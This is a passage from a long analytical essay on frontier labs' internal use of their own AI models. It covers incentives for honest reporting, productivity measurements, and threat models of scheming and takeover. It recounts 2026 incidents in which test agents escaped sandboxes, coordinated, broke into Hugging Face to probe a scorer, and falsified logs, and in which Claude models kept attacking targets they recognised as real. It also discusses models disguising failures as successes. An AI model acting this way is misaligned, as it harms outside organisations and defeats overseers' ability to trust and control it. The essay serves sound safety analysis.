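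The argument therefore holds only if labs pass on most of their costs, rather than just some, or if honesty is harder to improve than capability. There is some reason to believe that honesty is harder to improve. Greenblatt thinks that models oversell their work mainly because of how developers grade hard tasks during training, when a result that merely looks good can earn a reward. To correct this, developers need a better way to grade work that is difficult to check, which they don't need for raising the success rate on easily checked tasks.

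### Staff time is expensive

One reply is that labs employ some of the most expensive engineers in the world and will not want them to waste hours checking unreliable work. In the example, this changes c, the hours per attempt, unless every hour of staff time is equally expensive, because then the 8 hours of work by hand become more expensive too.

The reply is stronger if checking requires scarcer people than doing the work. Suppose only a senior researcher can check the program, and an hour of her time is worth three ordinary hours. Then c is 3, and the break-even success rate with perfect checking rises from 12.5 to 37.5 percent. If 5 percent of failures pass the check, the lab's own total is about 8.1 hours, and it stops delegating. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. A lab in that situation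 would benefit a great deal from a model whose reports on its own work it could trust.

A lab could also save staff time by having another model do the checking. A second model can catch faults that people miss, as the claude.ai incidents suggest, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that a checker with the same weaknesses as the worker will tend to miss the same faults. An automated checker can also check too little when it is told that the worker is reliable. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked short briefs against company filings. When he told it that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when he gave it the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

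Suppose an automated reviewer halves the researcher's time per attempt, to 30 minutes, but 7 percent of failures now pass instead of 5. The time the lab itself spends falls slightly, from 4.3 hours to 4.2, but the total time spent rises from 11.4 hours to 14.

### A bad result can ruin the lab's own work

A lab that relies on a fabricated result may waste a great deal of its own research, and this is probably the best reason to expect it to care about honesty. Such waste raises both D, the harm from each bad result, and b, the lab's share of that harm. Suppose that one bad result in ten spoils a training run worth 1,000 staff hours. The lab's own loss from each bad result then rises by an average of 100 hours, from 50 to 150, which is above the break-even point of 128. The lab now expects to spend about 9 hours, so it goes back to writing the program by hand.

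*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), which presents an economic model from the Bank for International Settlements, partly supports this reply. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the real problem. The agents' objective includes both the firm's profit and their score on that task. As they divert more capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful AI work becomes more profitable, so the agents have less reason to divert more.

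Pinter also includes a shared loss, which becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity. Each firm treats the probability of this loss as given, because its own contribution is tiny, and so ignores the harm it adds for others. Firms in his one-sector economy can therefore invest too much in AI, although one of his two-sector examples has too little investment in one sector. He asked several AI models for plausible values instead of estimating the model from data on real firms. Their central answers implied relatively little diversion, which is weak evidence about real companies and weaker still about labs.

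The lab can also protect itself without making its model more honest. It can test a dataset thoroughly before an expensive training run and check everything else quickly. That would prevent many of its own losses, but not necessarily those it passes on to others. Many bad results will also do too little damage for anyone to notice.

### The lab must later sell the model

A lab that intends to sell the model needs one that people outside the lab can use too. In the example, this raises the success rate the lab needs from 12.5 percent to 53 percent for the slower buyer. That is a large increase, but it mainly encourages the lab to improve capability. If 5 percent of failures still pass the researcher's check, using a model with a 53 percent success rate takes about 10.3 hours once those failures are counted, so using it inside the lab is still a bad idea overall.

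Sales can also raise b, because some of the harm the lab passed on will come back as lost revenue. If half of it does, the lab bears 125 of the 200 hours, just below the break-even point of 128. It still delegates, though it would stop delegating if slightly more of the harm came back, and it has much more reason to reduce the faults.

This works only for faults that customers can discover, which Greenblatt already expects labs to fix. It may also do little for the lab's own hardest work if customers use the model for other things. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less trustworthy than Anthropic's descriptions had led him to expect. He thinks this was partly because his use was unusual and partly because Anthropic had relied too heavily on its own measurements and its internal experience with the models. Finally, a model that its developer does not plan to release, such as Anthropic's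 Model 2, has no customers to raise the success rate the lab needs or the lab's share of the harm.

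## The case that internal use puts outsiders at risk

A model that breaks into other people's computers does them more serious harm than a false research result, which mostly wastes their time. It can do this harm before anyone outside the lab knows it exists.

### Dangers before release

METR, an outside evaluator, made this argument in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Most labs' safety policies then centred on tests shortly before public release. METR thinks such tests suit products that mainly endanger the buyer, such as a toy that could choke a child. But a powerful model can harm the public while only its developer has it, and METR describes three ways this could happen.

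One danger is theft. Whoever steals a model's weights, the numerical values set during training, can run it without the developer's safeguards. The weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist, even if the company withdraws the public service or stops its staff from using the model. Employees might also secretly use a powerful model for their own ends. Finally, the model itself might act on goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to computers outside the company. METR notes that this could happen even during training.

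A test just before release comes too late for any of these. METR thinks such tests are probably still necessary, but it also wants labs to check for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, forecast what their next model will be able to do, and monitor what happens inside the lab. It compares AI developers to researchers studying dangerous pathogens, who must take precautions long before anyone uses their results. The argument was sound but almost entirely theoretical, since METR gave no example of an unreleased model harming an outsider.

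### Apollo's two scenarios

Three months later, Stix and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examined two such dangers in more detail but did not cover theft.

In the first scenario Stix and colleagues describe, a lab loses control of its models. It puts a model to work on AI research, and the better model that results takes over the work. They assume that algorithms currently improve threefold a year, meaning that after a year the same performance needs a third of the computing power. If the model raised this to ninefold, each year would contain two successive threefold improvements, so a year of progress at the old pace would take six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but because improvements compound, it doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold improvement each year and would compress a year's progress into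 four months. Either way, staff would have less time to examine each model before the next one replaced it.

The danger comes from combining this speed with scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers don't share. Suppose a lab tells a model to improve AI research. The model cuts training costs to a third, so the developers give it more independence. It then meets obstacles, such as slow ethics reviews. Quietly getting around a rule helps it succeed, and training strengthens the habit because it rewards success. Computing power and access to other systems help with almost any goal, so the model accumulates those too. By the time anyone notices, the lab may depend on the model too heavily to remove it.

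This scenario requires that models can do most AI research, that nobody has found a reliable way to align them, that labs hand over authority faster than they can check the results, and that the model hides its behavior well enough to evade their monitoring. Each condition is plausible, but all four must be true at once. When Stix and colleagues wrote, models could not fully automate AI research, and researchers had seen only clumsy scheming in controlled experiments.

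In their other scenario, the model can be obedient. A company makes the same rapid progress, mostly through better software, so outsiders see no new data centres that might alert them. An executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a system that outperforms the best human experts at persuasion, hacking and military planning. A coup normally needs many people, any of whom might refuse to take part or reveal the plan, but a small group with enough capable AI could carry one out without them.

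This scenario assumes that software alone can drive AI progress, that the company can keep that progress secret, and that nobody else inside the company can see or stop what the group is doing. If progress also requires many new chips, outsiders would have some warning.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the AI field. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it ran them without many of the safeguards it applies to released models.

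Each task in the test asked an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were impossible. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had intended them to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

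The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. They had already worked out the answers by cheating, but expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. Many agents joined even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One set aside its doubts when another agent told it to go ahead. A few refused to take part.

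The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI didn't notice anything until 19 July, when an alert about its own systems led it to investigate. It publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

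OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy activity by the agents caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it didn't know how significant the messages were. They had the affected system repaired, and the tests resumed.

METR's account is only partly independent. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the report marks every important removal. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The missed warnings in May were outside the investigation's scope, so the evidence for them comes mainly from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent them.

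### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, the models did have access, and they treated real organisations as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems.

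Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is mostly fair, since the models had false instructions. But in all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 continued after its reasoning had identified the target as real. Mythos 5's reasoning raised that possibility, then dismissed it. A newer research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic rightly warns that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish that newer models behave better.

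The earliest incident was in April, and nobody at Anthropic noticed it until late July. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed either. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might have stayed undiscovered for much longer.

Other labs have had similar incidents. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Meta has seen models escape their test environments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cyber tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

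### Testing and daily work

The break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims happened during testing, not in the daily work of the labs' staff. Such tests count as development rather than internal deployment.

The tests were also unusually likely to go wrong, because the labs had told the models to hack and had removed safeguards. When OpenAI tried similar tasks with the instructions and supporting software its customers' models have, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI was monitoring most of its staff's coding agents, but not these tests. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and major training runs, which it thought were the riskiest uses.

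The incidents therefore confirm METR's general claim, since unreleased models did harm outsiders, but they are only indirect evidence about staff use because the harm came from the models' own actions. A test tied to release would have come too late, and OpenAI's main research model would never have been tested because there was no release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), about a later model with stronger hacking abilities, OpenAI now accepts that unauthorised actions by a model are a risk during internal development as well as after release.

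The incidents also complicate METR's advice to test earlier, because testing caused the harm. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training. Earlier tests may therefore involve less trustworthy models and need stronger containment.

Daily work also carries risks, because staff give their agents access to valuable code and internal systems that a well-designed test would keep out of reach. OpenAI had already suspended one long-running model after staff use exposed failures that its tests had missed. The tendencies that appeared in July are unlikely to vanish entirely whenever an agent has a more ordinary task.

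Parts of Apollo's loss-of-control scenario have appeared. During a training run that contributed to OpenAI's research model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced this behavior. In the July tests, some agents stopped pursuing their own tasks and collected access that might be useful to the group. Others looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

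But the agents were trying to pass a test, and they wrote out their plans in text that investigators could read. None of the incidents at either lab involved models building their own successors, and the incidents provide no evidence about theft, misuse by employees or a seizure of power.

Stix and colleagues feared that rapid progress inside a lab might give outsiders no warning. The warning that came in July was very visible, partly because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it. One of METR's investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thinks it might be the last warning that outsiders can see.

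### What the incidents cost the labs

The labs can reply that such incidents hurt them too, so they have a reason to prevent more. The agents at OpenAI caused an outage and took control of part of its research infrastructure. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code in its research clusters. It later paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

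OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work. Experts told Fortune that the investigation alone had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. It also paused some training environments, which OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes as a temporary halt in training.

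In September, another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused again, and this time it also temporarily stopped using its frontier models internally.

The labs bear some of the harm, but they chose the size of these pauses, and the August one did not stop OpenAI from selling its existing models. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the pause did not cover all research, training or customer products. Hugging Face had no say in the test but still had to deal with an intruder.

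The reply also holds only if the prospect of such costs makes labs careful beforehand. In July it didn't. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had already invested heavily in this kind of monitoring but hadn't applied it to these tests.

### Self-discipline or publicity?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the August pause as keeping a promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety. OpenAI did have a reason to pause that was unconnected with the bad publicity. Early results suggested that Astra, its next major model, might be dangerously good at hacking, which few people outside the company could have known unless OpenAI told them.

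The timing suggests that publicity mattered too. OpenAI restarted its tests within days of the early July outage, which was not public, but held back some of its training for weeks after the Hugging Face incident became public. This was partly because the leaders who dealt with the outage didn't understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios notes, which gave them a reason to look careful. Even so, Anthropic reached a different conclusion, saying that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed its stated safeguards.

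OpenAI's response to the September incident is better evidence of self-discipline. OpenAI says it contained that incident itself, and the access was brief and limited. It still paused training and internal use of its best models for 11 days, though by then it was under close public scrutiny.

Publicity seems to have informed Anthropic more than it pressured it. Anthropic learned from OpenAI what to look for, looked, and published what it found. This is to its credit, but its discovery depended on a competitor's disclosure, which followed an announcement by the victim. An incident that no victim notices may never lead to such disclosures.

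OpenAI has since resumed most of this work. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models restarted on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that frontier training now runs without internet access. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws. The company then claimed only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

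The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year found several further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though that number doesn't show how serious the incidents were or whether any of them began in the daily work of its staff.

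## How much research labs gain from their own models

The more a lab's own models speed up its research, the more risk and cost it will accept to keep using them. If the gain is small, revenue from customers should dominate the lab's decisions and their complaints will shape its models, but a lab that gains a lot may prefer to keep chips, and even whole models, for itself. Most of the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published on this in 2026 measure activity, such as code written or hours that agents ran, and it is hard to work out from them how much faster the research goes.

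### Code and self-estimates at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase. Before the company previewed Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have also given an estimate of 90 percent, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80 percent figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and because the remaining lines include code that other programs generated automatically.

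Authorship alone doesn't show how much anyone gained, because Claude counts as the author even when an engineer saves little time by having to explain every line of a change to it. The amount of code each engineer merges is a better measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude is the likely cause, given when the increase happened. Output per engineer had been flat for four years. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer.

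Anthropic concedes that eight is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. The company doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have no obvious reason to pad their work, but a model may write a longer program than a person would. Some of the new code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude produced over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because the company would hardly have assigned someone to them for that long.

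In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Because the comparison is with no AI, this figure includes the gains from earlier models as well as any that Mythos Preview added. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

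### An index and an intern

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI plays no part at level 0. At level 3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved.

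In August, 26 percent of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Describing level 4 as "leads" is generous, since a person still writes the prompt and supervises the work.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. If the models consistently overrated Claude's role, the error would probably distort the 26 percent figure more than the direction of the trend. Even an accurate index would measure only who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. If Claude began doing half of a lab's tasks at the same speed as people, the index would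 rise but research would go no faster, though it might cost less.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had met its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

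OpenAI reports that by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the humans had worked. But an agent that runs for 24 hours counts as three workdays even if it produces nothing useful.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine the tasks that researchers gave to agents, and found that success rates generally rose from January to July. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction, but a researcher still can't count on an agent to finish a day's work alone. The analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may well include much of the research where success is hardest to judge.

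OpenAI also reports that its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices it charges customers. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, or more than $1.75 million over the same period. OpenAI doesn't necessarily give up that much revenue, since it might not have found buyers for the same capacity. Still, it presumably believes its researchers gain a lot from the agents, since it allows them to use this much.

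### Why more code need not mean faster research

Writing code is only part of research. Someone also has to decide what to try, wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and persuade colleagues to adopt them. If only the coding becomes faster, the other steps limit the overall gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

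1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Suppose that coding takes up 40 of the 100 hours in a project and becomes eight times faster. The coding now takes 5 hours and everything else still takes 60, so the project takes 65 hours, which is about 1.5 times faster overall. Even if the coding took no time, the project would be only about 1.7 times faster. Coding would have to make up 57 percent of the original hours for an eightfold speedup in coding to double the speed of the project.

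This calculation is too pessimistic, because models also speed up some of the other steps. OpenAI found that agents are good at fixing problems with its research systems. Several of its teams used to hold sessions where researchers could bring experiments that weren't working, and one team stopped because attendance had declined. But high-level planning still accounted for a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

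The calculation is too optimistic if faster coding makes another step slower. Anthropic found that as its staff produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck. Suppose review takes 10 of the 60 other hours in the example, and the model's longer code doubles that to 20. The project then takes 5 + 20 + 50, or 75 hours, and the overall gain falls to about 1.3. Claude's automated reviews should reduce some of the delay. The company has a similar problem with ideas, because its staff now generate far more projects and tools than it can pursue.

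Experiments also need chips, and a lab can't get more of them by writing code faster. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. But its computing power had also grown considerably, so the agents may not have caused the increase.

One week in August suggests that chips were scarce at OpenAI. After the company restricted work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power, so OpenAI's researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments ready to run. If they were already short of chips, writing the code for still more experiments would mostly have increased the number waiting to run.

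Suppose that a lab's rate of progress is proportional to L^0.3 × K^0.7, where L is the amount of useful research labour, including work by agents, and K is computing power. If models quadruple L and K stays the same, progress becomes 4^0.3, or about 1.5, times as fast. Doubling the rate would take about ten times as much labour. But nobody knows the right exponents. If both were 0.5, quadrupling the labour would be enough to double the rate. The same survey answer of "four times" is therefore consistent with a modest acceleration or a large one.

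### Can people tell how much faster they are?

Survey answers may be wrong. In 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed they had saved 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

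The trial shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI tools make them faster, even immediately after doing the work. Its tools dated from early 2025 and were far weaker than Mythos Preview, so the result doesn't rule out gains for Anthropic's staff.

METR then began a second trial with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that developers were probably faster with AI than in the first trial, but that it could no longer measure the effect reliably. Many developers did not want to work without AI, even for pay, and some held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. This probably removed many of the cases in which AI helped most. A lab that ran such a trial on its own researchers would have the same difficulty, and it would also lose some of their output during the trial.

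Anthropic's surveys have drawn this criticism for some time. A post by wunan on LessWrong, an online forum, discusses an earlier report in which heavy users at the company reported a median gain of two times and a mean of more than three. The post quotes someone who suspected the numbers were inflated. Another remark on the page rejects them outright, on the grounds that METR's first trial showed people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

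METR criticized a smaller survey, in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff about Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used the answers to argue that the model could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR also noted that one respondent had never directly answered whether the model might soon be able to do an entry-level job. METR thought that even with a better survey, the argument would not have accounted for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could replace any researcher entirely.

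By October, Anthropic's staff estimated that its most capable internal model made them around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was about double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and a few very high estimates can raise an average considerably. The March figure of four was a median, so it isn't directly comparable with the October average.

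### METR's measurement of the pace

Progress in a lab's models is better evidence of faster research than researchers' impressions of their own speed. In August, Anthropic let METR staff look for such progress inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check so far on whether a lab's research has become faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

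METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Several of these models are for internal use only. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone looking only at the released models could still attribute the change to a single jump with Mythos.

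The result depends on how METR does the analysis, and other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer instead of only Anthropic's, it got 1.4. METR suggests that this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the growth since then, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

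METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, though it thinks other factors contributed to the increase in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.8. METR's headline is therefore compatible with the claim that AI has not yet doubled the pace of Anthropic's research.

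METR's figure is also compatible with the staff's much higher estimates, though it doesn't confirm them. With exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, as in the formula above, 12 times as much useful labour would make progress only about 2.1 times faster.

Anthropic's public estimates have been slightly lower than METR's. In its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude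 Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 means little as a measurement, but it can affect how a company classifies its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says those models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

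Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would help others go faster. That is a reasonable concern, and he accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to verify. METR said the public must now rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

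### Which figures outsiders have checked

Early in 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said that evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". METR's assessment has changed this only for Anthropic, and only for the overall pace.

| Figure | Basis | Outside check at publication |
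|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80 percent of merged code | Anthropic's code records | None |
| Eight times as much merged code per engineer | Anthropic's code records | None |
| Four times the output | Self-estimates by 130 staff | None, though METR had criticised an earlier survey |
| Claude "leads" 26 percent of research and development | Internal records rated by Anthropic's models | None, but Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators |
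| Automated research intern | OpenAI's own measurements | None |
| Progress about twice as fast | Anthropic's data, analysed by METR | METR's own analysis, with most of the key evidence withheld |

The companies also have financial reasons to care how these numbers look. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) points out that Anthropic released its June figures a week after filing confidentially to go public, and that some observers suspected hype. A company might well exaggerate its progress to impress investors, but high figures can also bring regulation and trigger its own safety commitments, so it has reasons to understate its progress too. METR concluded that Anthropic's August report, on the whole, understated the acceleration.

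### Whether the gains compound

Doubling a lab's research pace once is valuable, and the benefit could keep growing if the better models that result speed up research further. In a simplified case, each improvement in a lab's models speeds up research enough to bring a further improvement half as large. An initial gain of 1 then leads to gains of 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and the total approaches 2 before progress returns to its normal pace. If each gain instead brought another at least as large, the acceleration would sustain itself.

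*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and eight other economists, examines what determines the strength of this feedback. In a note for METR (2026), two of its authors say the most uncertain link is between better models and faster progress in algorithms. They list several things that could end an acceleration early, including shortages of data or computing power. Models might also become very good at AI research without improving as much at anything else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. But they describe their estimates of the economic model's parameters as very loose, and they call on labs to release more data.

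*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation in which fully automating software research, along with 5 percent of the work in other sectors, makes growth explosive within six years. No lab has come close to fully automating its software research. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change.

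METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic too, and saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of data or computing power, or slower progress in algorithms, would significantly slow the company within 12 months. This is harder to reconcile with a long queue for chips, but the evidence for that queue comes from OpenAI, and METR's view changed during the assessment. METR's published list of possible bottlenecks doesn't mention human review, which Anthropic had identified as a bottleneck in June.

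Davidson and colleagues' model includes a second loop, in which higher output funds more research. Sales do the same for a lab, because revenue buys the chips that its researchers and their agents use. Internal use therefore takes chips that could serve customers now, but the lab needs revenue from those customers to buy more chips later. A lab working at 1.8 times its old pace does in six months what used to take almost 11. It has a strong reason to let its staff use the newest model as soon as possible, but it can still sell the model later.

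## Whether automated research rewards honest work or only checkable results

A lab whose research depends on its own models has a strong reason to want truthful ones, because a fabricated result can waste its work. A lab that keeps losing time this way will presumably train its models to stop fabricating results. On this view, automating research gives a lab more reason to make its models honest than selling chatbots does, because a falsehood that may satisfy a customer cannot make a training run succeed.

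The objection is that a lab can reward only what it can observe. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks during training. It succeeds at 60, admits that it failed at 20, and disguises the other 20 failures as successes. If the lab catches 19 of the disguised failures, it rewards 61 attempts, one of them dishonest. If it catches only 5, it rewards 75 attempts, 15 of them dishonest. Disguising a failure then earns a reward three times in four, while admitting one earns nothing, so training will strengthen the habit of disguising failures even if everyone at the lab wants the truth.

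Both arguments lead to the same conclusion for a checkable task, meaning one whose result takes much less work to verify than to produce. Code either runs or fails, so running it exposes a false claim that it works, and the model can pass only by doing the job. The arguments lead to different conclusions when the job is to choose a research direction, interpret an ambiguous result or argue that a model is safe. No quick test settles such questions, so the lab has to rely on somebody's judgement, and a model that is good at seeming right may do as well as one that is right.

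In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how well people can evaluate it. He calls the easiest kind "number go up", where the main question is whether some measurement improved. "Normal science" is harder because people must judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, though further experiments can correct a wrong answer. He is most worried about conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall strategy for AI safety, where people can do little except think and argue. There is now a good deal of evidence about how well AI agents can improve a number, but much less about how they handle questions that call for judgement.

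### Improving a number

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code must pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

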